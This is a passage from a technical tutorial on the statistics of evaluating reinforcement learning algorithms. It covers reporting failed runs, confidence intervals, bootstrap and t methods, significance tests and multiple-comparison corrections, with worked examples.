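On a four-legged robot called Ant with random starting positions, SAC had the highest average return, 7,269, against 5,156 for an evolutionary method designed to be consistent. When each point of spread was penalized by α = 2,000 points of return, the order reversed, with SAC scoring 3,646 and the evolutionary method 4,865. But SAC's spread was only 1.7 points, so α has to exceed about 1,300 for the evolutionary method to score higher, and few users would give up 1,300 points of average return for one point of consistency. With noise added to the robot's actions, SAC's spread was 119, and an α of about 17 was enough to reverse the order.

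The measure also fails on the paper's own breakfast example. If all the good breakfasts are equally good, more than half the days match the median, so the median absolute deviation is zero even though the robot sometimes burns the eggs. An average over the worst tenth of days would reflect the burned eggs.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) counts how often an agent breaks a rule in each episode, for example by attacking creatures. It reports the mean, the standard deviation, the share of episodes with at least one violation, and the average over the worst tenth of episodes. It compares methods at nearly equal average returns, so that a method can't look safer because its agents achieve less. The paper counts violations instead of recording only whether one occurred, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with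 mean *m* is always √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which gives no information beyond the mean.

### Plotting the runs

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares ways to draw a distribution, using 100 runs each of PPO and SAC on 59 simulated-robot tasks. Some PPO distributions looked roughly like a bell curve, some were lopsided and others had two peaks. The bands papers usually draw (the mean plus or minus a standard error or a standard deviation, or a confidence interval for the interquartile mean) often left out much of the data. Box plots with whiskers from the 5th to the 95th percentile covered most of the data regardless of the distribution's shape.

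A box plot suits 100 runs but not five. With five runs, the usual method of calculating quartiles puts the edges of the box at the second-lowest and second-highest scores, and a 5th percentile means very little.

**Plotting a dot for every run** works with any number of runs up to a few dozen, and it is the best choice for five. B's two failures are obvious in such a plot. A table of runs shows the same results and has room for more columns. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists each run's training results next to its success in the final test, which ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. The run with the best training results came sixth in the test, which a plot of the averages could not have shown.

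**A cumulative curve** shows, for each score on the horizontal axis, the share of runs that reached at least that score. B's curve drops to 80% just above 5, stays there until 67, then falls to zero after 73. A's curve stays at 100% until 46 and reaches zero after 55. A reader who needs a score of 40 can see that all of A's runs reach it but only 80% of B's do. For a score of 60, the figures are 0% and 80%. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) draws such curves for two groups of 16 runs on one robot task. Performance profiles extend the idea to many games. With five runs, the curve falls in steps of 20%, so it is accurate but contains no more information than plotting the five scores as dots.

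A **violin plot** draws a smooth outline that is wide where many runs scored and narrow where few did. The outline is made by spreading each run into a small bump and adding up the bumps, so it can be wide at scores that no run got. With the default smoothing in SciPy, a common Python library, B's outline at 57 is about three-quarters as wide as at its widest point, although no run scored between 5 and 67. The outline also extends well below zero and above 90. Violin plots need many more than ten runs, and an author who uses one should draw the individual runs on top.

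Learning curves can show individual runs too, as thin lines behind the mean or the median agent. Bjorck and colleagues plotted 40 runs of a robot-control algorithm both as an average with a shaded band and as separate lines. On a simulated walking task, the average and band showed only that the results varied a lot. The separate lines showed that most runs did well, but several had learned nothing halfway through training, and most of these never recovered.

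### Runs that diverged or never learned

A run diverges when the numbers inside its network grow out of control, so that its play collapses or the program stops with an error. Other runs stay stable but never learn. Researchers may want to leave out both kinds, and papers rarely report whether they did.

The walker experiment is a good reason to keep failed runs, because investigating them led to a fix. Without those runs, the variation on that task was fairly small, so Bjorck and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. Runs that shared the same starting weights and early experience did not tend to succeed or fail together, which ruled out an unlucky start. The cause was in the network that chose the actions. Its outputs had grown so large that every action was at the limit of the allowed range, where the learning signal nearly vanishes. Limiting the size of the numbers that feed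 the last layer largely prevented this and, combined with other fixes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three.

Researchers who study animals sometimes exclude individuals that perform badly. Patterson and colleagues explain that biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, so they have a reason for excluding an animal that doesn't depend on its result. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason for excluding an agent. Patterson and colleagues found rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space and lost points until the episode limit stopped them. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode. The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter of the scores, would remove such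 agents from the summary of a single game, and would remove both of B's failures.

A report should give the number of failed runs and define failure, ideally with a rule fixed before the experiment. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) does most of this. Some of its runs get stuck in short loops of actions, and it reports that 6 of 8 runs escaped. It gives the mean over all runs and the mean over those that escaped, which was 0.83. The mean over successful runs is useful to someone who can detect a failure and train again, but on its own it overstates what to expect from a single run.

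A run that stopped with an error may have no final score, so researchers must assign one, such as the last score before the error or the score of random play. The choice barely affects the median. B's median is 69.5 whether the failed runs count as 5 or as −100, but its mean falls from 57 to 36. In games where an agent loses points until a time limit stops it, such as Lunar Lander, the mean also depends on the time limit. It is safest to state the value used and give the median and the number of failed runs alongside the mean.

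If a run ended because a disk filled up or a machine lost power, repeating it with the same random seed is reasonable, since the cause had nothing to do with the algorithm. Repeating a diverged run with new seeds until one works is reasonable only if the paper presents the retries as part of the algorithm and counts the training they use. If B fails a fifth of the time, ten successful runs take 12.5 attempts on average. A fair report on B might read: "B learned the game in 8 of 10 runs. The mean score was 57 over all ten runs and 70 over the eight that learned; the other two scored 5 each."

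## Confidence intervals for one game

Algorithm B averaged 57 over its ten runs, and ten new runs would have given a different average. A confidence interval shows how far this average could plausibly be from the true mean, the value the average would approach as the number of runs grows. The interval applies to one fully specified algorithm on one game, with a fixed training length and scoring method.

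### What "95%" refers to

Suppose 100 laboratories each train algorithm A ten times and compute a 95% confidence interval from their own ten scores. The intervals will differ, and about 95 of them should contain A's true mean. The 95% is the procedure's success rate over many repetitions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, points out that any one published interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and that the 95% holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

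Many readers instead think a published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true mean. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and traces it to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that misreadings of intervals are common even among experienced, well-educated people.

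Suppose someone trains B only five times and gets 68, 72, 70, 71 and 69. The standard calculation, explained below, gives an interval of 68.0 to 72.0. But if B fails in a fifth of its runs, its true mean is about 57, and anyone aware of the failures would know that the interval misses it. To attach a probability to one particular range, a researcher has to add an assumption about which scores were plausible before the experiment. Bayesian methods do this, and the resulting range is called a credible interval.

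A confidence interval for the mean is a range for the average score, whereas a tolerance interval is a range for individual runs. A's confidence interval is 48.0 to 52.0, but four of its ten runs scored outside it.

### Student's t interval

Suppose the scores of an algorithm's runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average x̄ of *n* runs then varies from experiment to experiment with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, and in 95% of experiments

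−1.96 ≤ (x̄ − μ) / (σ/√*n*) ≤ 1.96

Rearranging this shows that the range x̄ ± 1.96 × σ/√*n* contains μ in 95% of experiments.

In practice nobody knows σ, so researchers replace it with *s*, the standard deviation of the observed runs, which they compute by dividing the sum of squared deviations by *n* − 1. The quantity *s*/√*n* is the standard error. But *s* is itself an estimate. Three runs may happen to land close together, which makes *s* far too small and the interval far too narrow. In 1908 William Gosset, writing as "Student", worked out how much wider the interval has to be to allow for this:

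x̄ ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

The multiplier *t* depends only on the confidence level and the number of runs.

| Runs | Multiplier *t* for 95% | Distance from the mean to each end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 8.98 × *s* |
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.48 × *s* |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.24 × *s* |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 × *s* |
| 30 | 2.045 | 0.37 × *s* |
| 1,000 | 1.962 | 0.06 × *s* |

Extra runs lower the multiplier and raise √*n*, so the first few narrow the interval a great deal. Going from three runs to five halves its width. A single run has no standard deviation and therefore no interval. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

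For A, the standard error is 2.79/√10 = 0.88, and 50 ± 2.262 × 0.88 gives 48.0 to 52.0. For B, the standard error is 27.5/√10 = 8.68, which gives 37.4 to 76.6. The upper end of B's interval is higher than any score B achieved. The t interval is always symmetric about the mean, which suits normally distributed scores but not B's two clusters.

Some papers multiply the standard error by 1.96 whatever the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), for example, defines its 95% interval this way and notes that experiments with few seeds are common. If the scores are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average contains the true mean 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

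Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the scores before using the t interval, to see whether they look roughly normal. They note that the formula can be applied to as few as two runs, but that so few runs can't show whether its normality assumption is reasonable.

### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the algorithm could produce, draws new samples from them, and measures how much the average varies across those samples. It doesn't assume a normal distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated method, in which an algorithm updates one estimate from another.

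1. Draw *n* scores at random from the *n* observed scores, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the average of this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

For a difference between two algorithms, resample each algorithm's runs separately, subtract one average from the other, and sort the differences.

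For A this gives about 48.4 to 51.7, close to the t interval but narrower. For B it gives about 38 to 70. The average of a resample of B depends almost entirely on how many failed runs it contains, and is about 70 with no failures and 37.5 with five. The interval extends further below 57 than above it, so it fits B's scores better than a symmetric range.

Many people use the bootstrap because they have few runs. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, considers this backward because the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow in small samples. Resampling understates the spread by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), and the method has no equivalent of the larger multiplier that the t interval uses. For well-behaved data, these two effects make the bootstrap interval about 82% as wide as the t interval with ten runs, and 63% as wide with five. Hesterberg suggests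 compensating with more extreme percentiles, which for ten runs are the 0.86th and 99.14th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. With five runs, coverage remains poor even after this correction.

The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same scores. *How Many Random Seeds?* compared two variants of a robot-control algorithm on HalfCheetah, with five runs each, and the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905. The bootstrap interval for the difference was 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero, while a t interval computed from the published means and standard deviations runs from about −370 to 3,130. Ten runs of each variant also favoured the second one, which agrees with the bootstrap result. In another comparison in the same paper, both groups of five runs came from the same algorithm, so the true difference was zero, but the bootstrap interval was 259 to 1,564.

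Patterson and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap by default, because it needs few assumptions, and switching to the t interval if the scores look normal. But *How Many Random Seeds?* advises against bootstrapping fewer than 20 runs, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) raised that minimum to 50 in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. For the three to ten runs per game that most papers report, the t interval is the safer choice, even though its assumption of normality is often wrong.

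### Standard error bands

Many learning curves have a shaded band of one standard error on either side of the average. This band is much narrower than a 95% interval, less than half as wide with ten runs and less than a quarter as wide with three. If the scores are normal, a band of one standard error contains the true mean 58% of the time with three runs, 63% with five and 66% with ten. The share never rises above about 68%, however many runs there are. (Patterson and colleagues give 50% for ten runs, which is too low.)

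They advise against reporting standard errors, since a standard error band is a confidence interval at a low confidence level that nobody chose. Readers need to know which kind of band a plot shows to judge the result, so the caption should give the type of interval, the confidence level and the number of runs.

### The interval for a difference

A paper that compares A and B makes a claim about the difference between them, so it should report an interval for that difference. If the two sets of runs are independent, the interval is

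(x̄_B − x̄_A) ± *t* × √(*s*_A²/*n*_A + *s*_B²/*n*_B)

The multiplier comes from the same distribution as before, but with a number of degrees of freedom (*n* − 1 for a single group) that depends on both groups:

ν = (*s*_A²/*n*_A + *s*_B²/*n*_B)² / [(*s*_A²/*n*_A)²/(*n*_A − 1) + (*s*_B²/*n*_B)²/(*n*_B − 1)]

This is Welch's method, which allows the two algorithms to have different spreads. For A and B, the standard error of the difference is 8.73 and ν is 9.2. If the spreads were equal, ν would be 18. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, so A's ten consistent runs add very little to ν. The multiplier is about 2.26, so the interval is 7 ± 19.7.

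| Range | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side | 49.1 to 50.9 | 48.3 to 65.7 | −1.7 to 15.7 |
| 95% t interval | 48.0 to 52.0 | 37.4 to 76.6 | −12.7 to 26.7 |
| 95% percentile bootstrap | 48.4 to 51.7 | 38 to 70 | −12 to 21 |

The t interval for the difference includes zero, so these runs aren't enough to tell which algorithm has the higher mean. They don't show that the means are equal either, since the interval ranges from B being 12 points worse to B being 26 points better.

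Two algorithms can differ even if their separate intervals overlap, though readers comparing the intervals by eye often conclude otherwise. Suppose algorithms C and D average 50 and 56 over ten runs each, both with a standard deviation of 5. Their 95% intervals are 46.4 to 53.6 and 52.4 to 59.6, which overlap, but the interval for the difference is 1.3 to 10.7, which excludes zero. Separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the averages exceeds the sum of the two half-widths. The uncertainty in the difference is smaller than that sum because chance errors in two independent averages partly cancel. If two separate t intervals don't overlap, there is good evidence of a difference, but Patterson and colleagues warn that requiring this misses many real differences.

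A narrow interval for a difference can also support a claim that two algorithms perform about equally. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had to learn a hidden rule of their environment with agents that were given the rule from the start. On one task, with 50 runs of each, both algorithms had a final return of about 84. The difference was −0.1, with an interval of −0.3 to 0.1, so any real gap is probably too small to matter.

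### Three runs

With three runs, the percentile bootstrap fails because its 95% interval is just the range from the lowest score to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement from three runs, and one of them picks the lowest run every time. That happens in 1/27 of resamples, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest score. The same argument applies to the upper end.

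A "95% bootstrap interval" from three runs is the range from the worst score to the best, and running more resamples doesn't change it. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution, each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean. The range misses the mean only if all three runs fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the interval contains the mean 75% of the time. Suppose three runs score 46, 50 and 54. The bootstrap interval is 46 to 54, while the t interval is 40.1 to 59.9. The t interval is wide because three runs provide very little information about the spread.

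### DQN on PuddleWorld

Even ten runs can give a badly wrong interval if an algorithm fails only occasionally. Patterson and colleagues show this with DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of its runs end with very low scores and the rest do well. The chance that ten runs include no failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

In their example, one run in twenty fails, but all ten sampled runs did well. The sample mean was therefore far above the true mean, which they estimated from 250 runs, and the spread was too small. Four of the intervals they drew, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap, did not contain the true mean. A larger multiplier or a better resampling method doesn't solve this problem, because the ten scores give no sign that some runs fail.

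More generally, Hesterberg argues that when data are skewed, an accurate interval has to extend further towards the long tail, because the sample may have caught too little of it. The usual intuition is instead to discount the extreme scores. The percentile bootstrap makes only part of the adjustment for skew, and the t interval makes none.

Patterson and colleagues conclude that the only solution is to collect more runs. In their example, about 20 were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average, but these numbers are not a general rule. Even when the failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failures is 36% with 20 runs and 21% with 30, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

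### The Bernstein interval

One interval in the PuddleWorld example did contain the true mean. The Bernstein interval makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and requires only that scores lie within a known range of width *R*. One common version for 95% confidence is

x̄ ± [ *s* × √(2 ln 60 / *n*) + 3*R* ln 60 / *n* ]

(Here *s* is computed by dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1.) The second term allows for rare extreme scores that the sample may have missed, and it doesn't depend on how much the observed scores vary. If A's game has scores from 0 to 100, the second term alone is 123 points with ten runs, so the interval covers every possible score. With 1,000 runs, the whole interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the average.

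On PuddleWorld, the Bernstein interval from ten runs covered most of the possible range. Patterson and colleagues needed up to 1,000 runs with the Bernstein interval to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, but only 30 with the percentile bootstrap. The bootstrap needs fewer runs partly because, unlike the Bernstein interval, it relies on the sample containing a fair share of the failures, and its interval can be wrong when the sample doesn't. The Bernstein interval is also hard to use on games without a maximum score, where *R* has no obvious value.

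### Runs that either succeed or fail

When each run can only succeed or fail, a t interval or a bootstrap has an obvious flaw. If all five runs succeed, the standard deviation is zero and both give an interval of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, designed for proportions, avoids this. For *k* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, it is

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

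Five successes out of five give an interval of 57% to 100% for the success rate. B's eight out of ten give 49% to 94%, so B may fail in as many as half of its runs or as few as one in seventeen. Corazza and colleagues use this interval for the share of runs that learned to trigger a hidden change in the environment. Even when all 50 runs did so, the interval was 92.9% to 100%.

### Paired runs and learning curves

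Sometimes a researcher can make two algorithms face the same luck, for example by giving run 1 of each algorithm the same starting positions, then doing the same for run 2, and so on. The analysis can then use the difference within each pair, *D* = *G*_A − *G*_B, where *G* is a run's return, and compute an ordinary t or bootstrap interval from the *n* differences. This removes the variation that the two runs share:

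variance of *D* = variance of *G*_A + variance of *G*_B − 2 × covariance

Patterson and colleagues use this to compare the learning curves of DQN and EQRC on Mountain Car. When they plot each algorithm with its own band, the two are almost impossible to tell apart early in training. Plotting the average of *D* at every step with a single band makes the early differences easier to see. Wherever the band excludes zero, one algorithm is ahead, and the height of the curve shows by how much.

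The 95% confidence level applies to each step separately, so on a curve with hundreds of steps, the interval has many chances to exclude zero briefly by luck. A short stretch where it excludes zero is weak evidence of a difference unless the researchers chose that part of training in advance.

Using the same seed may not pair two runs if one random number generator serves the whole program. Initializing two networks of different sizes uses different amounts of random numbers, so the environment then begins in a different state for each agent, even though both runs used seed 0. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment.

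It isn't clear how much pairing helps in deep reinforcement learning. Colas and colleagues treat the runs of different algorithms as unpaired. Small differences between two agents cascade during training, so the randomness they share may stop mattering early on. Corazza and colleagues paired their 50 runs by seed, but judging by the rounded figures, the interval for the difference quoted above is about as wide as it would have been with independent runs. When pairing doesn't help, it widens the interval only slightly. With ten runs per algorithm and equal spreads, the multiplier rises from 2.10 to 2.26. The pairs have to come from the design of the experiment, because matching runs after seeing their scores would make the interval meaningless.

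### Intervals over test episodes

An interval computed from one agent's test episodes applies only to that agent, not to the one the next training run will produce, so extra episodes can't replace extra runs.

Pooling the episodes of several runs doesn't fix this. In the earlier example of five runs with 100 test episodes each, the average had a standard error of 5. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives about 2.3, and the resulting "95%" interval contains the algorithm's true mean only about 63% of the time. With 1,000 episodes per run, coverage falls to about 24%.

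*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found the same problem in tests of AI agents that operate ordinary software. In its simulations, a bootstrap that resampled only repeated attempts at the same tasks gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 17% of the time. Also resampling the environment configurations raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%. A bootstrap therefore has to resample every source of variation that the claim covers.

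A bootstrap interval for a claim about an algorithm on one game should come from resampling training runs. Corazza and colleagues trained 50 agents per algorithm and tested each on 50 episodes, then computed their intervals by resampling the 50 runs rather than the 2,500 episodes.

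## Significance tests and p-values

Algorithm B averaged 7 points more than algorithm A over ten runs each, but the interval for the difference ran from about −13 to 27. Many papers report a p-value instead of an interval, often marking values below 0.05 with a star or bold type. Intervals and p-values are computed from the same scores, often with the same arithmetic, but p-values are easier to misread, and the choice of test can reverse the conclusion.

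### What a p-value measures

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two algorithms have the same mean score. The p-value is the probability that an experiment of the same size would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction. Researchers choose a threshold α before the experiment, nearly always 0.05, and call the difference significant if the p-value is below α.

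A false positive is a significant result for two algorithms that have the same mean. At a significance threshold of α = 0.05, this happens in one in twenty comparisons between such algorithms if the test's assumptions hold. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example in which Welch's test returned p = 0.031 for two groups of five runs of the same algorithm. A false negative is a real difference that the test misses. Lowering α produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, while adding runs reduces false negatives without adding false positives.

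*Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides by Sigaud, mistakenly defines the p-value as the risk of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. That risk is α, and it applies only to comparisons with no true difference. *How Many Random Seeds?*, which Sigaud co-wrote, defines the p-value correctly. Neither α nor the p-value is the probability that a significant result is wrong.

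If researchers make 1,000 comparisons and 100 of them involve a real difference, about 45 of the other 900 will be significant by chance at α = 0.05. If the test detects 80% of the real differences, 45 of the 125 significant results are false positives, or 36%. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test with five runs per algorithm detected a difference of one standard deviation only 27% of the time. At that rate, more than 60% of the significant results would be false positives. Patterson and colleagues cite statistical simulations in which a result with p = 0.05 has up to a 26% chance of being a false positive. The exact chance depends on how often researchers test ideas that work, which nobody knows.

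### Three tests on the same twenty runs

**Welch's t-test** compares means. It divides the difference between the averages by the standard error of that difference:

*t* = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √(*s*_A²/*n*_A + *s*_B²/*n*_B) = 7 / 8.73 = 0.80

With 9.2 degrees of freedom, a value this far from zero in either direction has a probability of about 0.44. Student's t-test assumes equal spreads, but the spreads here are very different. Welch's test gives p < 0.05 exactly when the 95% Welch interval for the difference excludes zero.

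**The Mann-Whitney rank test** uses only the order of the scores. Pairing every run of B with every run of A gives 100 pairs. B's eight good runs each beat all ten of A's, and its two failed runs lose to all ten, so B wins 80 pairs. If the two algorithms had identical score distributions, B would win 50 on average. The probability of a count at least as far from 50 as 80 would then be between 0.02 and 0.03, depending on how the software calculates it.

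**The permutation test** shuffles the A and B labels on the scores. If A and B had the same distribution, it would be chance whether a given score came from A or B.

1. Put all twenty scores together.
2. Assign ten of them to group A and ten to group B at random, and compute the difference between the group averages.
3. Repeat for many random assignments, or for all 184,756 possible ones.
4. The p-value is the share of assignments with a difference of at least 7 in either direction.

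For A and B that share is about 46%. The difference after shuffling depends mostly on which group receives the two scores of 5.

| Test | What it compares | p-value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Welch | Means | 0.44 |
| Permutation, using the averages | Means | 0.46 |
| Mann-Whitney | How often a run of B beats a run of A | 0.02 to 0.03 |

An author could therefore call the same twenty scores significant or not, depending on the test. The two results are compatible because a run of B usually beats a run of A, but B's rare failures score so low that the data can't establish which algorithm has the higher mean. The rank test ignores how low those scores are. If B's two failed runs had scored 45 instead of 5, they would still have lost every pairing and the rank test would have given the same p-value, but Welch's p-value would have fallen to about 0.002. The rank test therefore suits someone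 who only wants to know which algorithm is more likely to score higher when one run of each is compared.

Henderson and colleagues also recommended the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which detects any difference between two distributions. It gives p ≈ 0.002 for A and B. Colas and colleagues advise against it because a difference in shape doesn't show which algorithm performs better.

### How often the tests raise false alarms

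Colas and colleagues measured how six tests behave when their assumptions fail. They drew scores from three artificial distributions, which were normal, two-peaked and log-normal (with a long tail of high scores). They also used 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. To measure false positives, they shifted the distributions so that the true difference was zero, drew a sample from each, ran a test with α = 0.05, and repeated this a thousand times. A sound test should be significant in about 5% of the repeats.

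| Scores compared, with a true difference of zero | Welch's test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked against two-peaked with twice the spread | Somewhat above 5% with fewer than 10 runs | Above 10% |
| Log-normal against log-normal with twice the spread | About 7%, even with 50 runs | At most 5% with more than 10 runs |
| Normal against log-normal with twice the spread | About 10%, even with many runs | Very high, and rising with more runs |

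The bootstrap test, which checks whether a percentile bootstrap interval excludes zero, gave far too many false positives with fewer than about 40 runs, even when both samples came from the same normal distribution. Otherwise, the six tests had similar power to detect real differences. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test because it was among the most robust and always gave slightly fewer false positives than Student's. Since its false-positive rate can reach 10% on skewed scores, they suggest using α = 0.01 when in doubt to keep the actual rate below 5%.

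They treated the rank test as a test of medians, so "no true difference" meant equal medians. But if one distribution is symmetric and the other has a long upper tail, equal medians don't give equal chances of winning a pairing. The rank test then detects a real imbalance, which is why the "false" positives become more frequent with more runs. The result shows that the rank test is a poor test of medians, and it is also a poor test of means. When both distributions are symmetric and two-peaked, each algorithm wins half the pairings, so the false alarms in the first row are a real fault of the test.

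They also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but the problem is probably in their program. With three runs per algorithm there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and two of them (the observed one and its mirror image) always give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 0.1, and the test should never be significant at 0.05. In their tables it was significant 12% of the time for a difference of half a standard deviation, which is roughly what would happen if the program didn't count assignments that tie with the observed one. A permutation test that counts them has a false-positive rate no higher than the chosen level when the algorithms have identical distributions, however few runs there are.

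On the real HalfCheetah scores, false-positive rates stayed close to 5% for nearly all the tests. SAC and TD3 had similar spreads (TD3's standard deviation was 15% larger), so this case was much easier than A against B.

### A p-value for every game

Papers that report results game by game often run one test per game. Suppose two algorithms perform identically on all 57 games of the usual Atari suite, and the runs on different games are independent. The chance of at least one false positive at p < 0.05 is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or about 95%, and the expected number is nearly three. Any explanation of why the new algorithm suits those games would be mistaken, because the differences are due to chance.

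Three common corrections address this. Let *m* be the number of tests.

**Bonferroni** compares each p-value with α/*m*. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most α, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. This holds even if the tests are dependent.

The **Holm** correction sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. It compares the lowest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

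**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of the *m* p-values is at most *k*α/*m*, and counts the *k* smallest as significant. The guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, and separate training runs on each game meet this condition.

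The table applies all three to invented p-values from ten games, with α = 0.05.

| Game | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0180 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0280 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
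| 7 | 0.0450 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.005 | up to 0.05 | up to 0.05 |

Seven games are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and six with Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm or Bonferroni suits a paper that makes claims about particular games and needs all of them to be true. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for deciding which games to study further, where a few false positives do little harm. If researchers chose one game before the experiment because their hypothesis concerned it, the test on that game needs no correction.

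Each added algorithm also adds tests. Comparing a new method with five older ones on 57 games takes 285 tests. Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons instead of correcting for a large number of them. To test a new way of sampling stored experience, for example, a researcher could add it to DQN and to another algorithm and compare each with its original version. The researcher doesn't need to compare the modified DQN with the unmodified version of the other algorithm, because the result has no bearing on the hypothesis.

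Testing at every point of a learning curve causes the same problem. Colas and colleagues propose fixing a rule in advance, such as declaring a difference if more than 50 of the last 100 evaluations are significant. To keep the chance of wrongly declaring a difference at or below 5%, they multiply α by the required count and divide by the number of tests, so the threshold for each evaluation is 0.05 × 50/100 = 0.025. The correction is mild because the rule requires many significant results.

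### The lowest p-value that a few runs can give

Permutation and rank tests count arrangements of the runs, so their p-values have a minimum. With *n* runs of each algorithm, the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* of the 2*n* runs, and it occurs when every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

| Runs of each algorithm | Ways to split them | Lowest two-sided p-value |
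|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 |

With three runs per algorithm, a rank test cannot give a result significant at 0.05, however large the gap. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, it never detected even a difference of two standard deviations at that sample size.

With 57 games, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/57, or about 0.00088. An exact test needs at least seven runs per game to produce a p-value that low. Holm's method has the same requirement, because its first comparison uses the same limit. Benjamini-Hochberg can find significant differences with five runs per game, but only if the algorithms' scores overlap little or not at all on at least ten games.

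Welch's test has no minimum p-value, so it can fall below the Bonferroni threshold with five runs if the averages are more than three standard deviations apart. But it assumes that scores are normally distributed. A p-value of 0.0005 depends on the far tails of the distribution, which can't be estimated from five runs and are where reinforcement learning scores are least likely to be normal.

### Paired tests

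The paired t-test works on the differences within pairs of runs, as the paired interval does, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

*t* = D̄ / (*s*_D/√*n*), with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom

Patterson and colleagues favour the paired test because it can need far fewer runs when both agents face the same random conditions, such as the same starting positions in PuddleWorld.

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, so it narrows the 95% interval only if the paired scores are correlated enough. If both sets of scores have the same spread, the correlation must exceed 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten.

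On Atari, correlations that high between two algorithms seem unlikely, since Agarwal and colleagues got nearly unrelated scores even from one algorithm trained twice with the same seeds. Sharing the game's seed doesn't preserve the pairing for long either. With sticky actions, the game would repeat both agents' actions at the same moments, but the agents would soon be in different situations, where a repeated action has different consequences. Pairing is more likely to help when the shared randomness recurs throughout training whatever the agent does, as with a fixed list of starting positions.

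Sigaud notes that researchers can use different seeds for the agent and the same seed for the environment. This works if each pair of runs has its own environment seed. If all the runs shared one environment seed, the test couldn't show whether the result holds under different randomness in the game.

Exact paired tests also have a higher minimum p-value. The sign test counts how many pairs each algorithm wins and compares the count with what a fair coin would give. With n pairs, its lowest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. Five pairs give a minimum of 0.0625, which is too high for significance at the 0.05 level even on one game. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for 57 games takes at least twelve pairs.

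### What counts as one observation

As with confidence intervals, the independent unit for a claim about an algorithm is the training run. Treating anything smaller as independent can produce a tiny p-value from almost no evidence.

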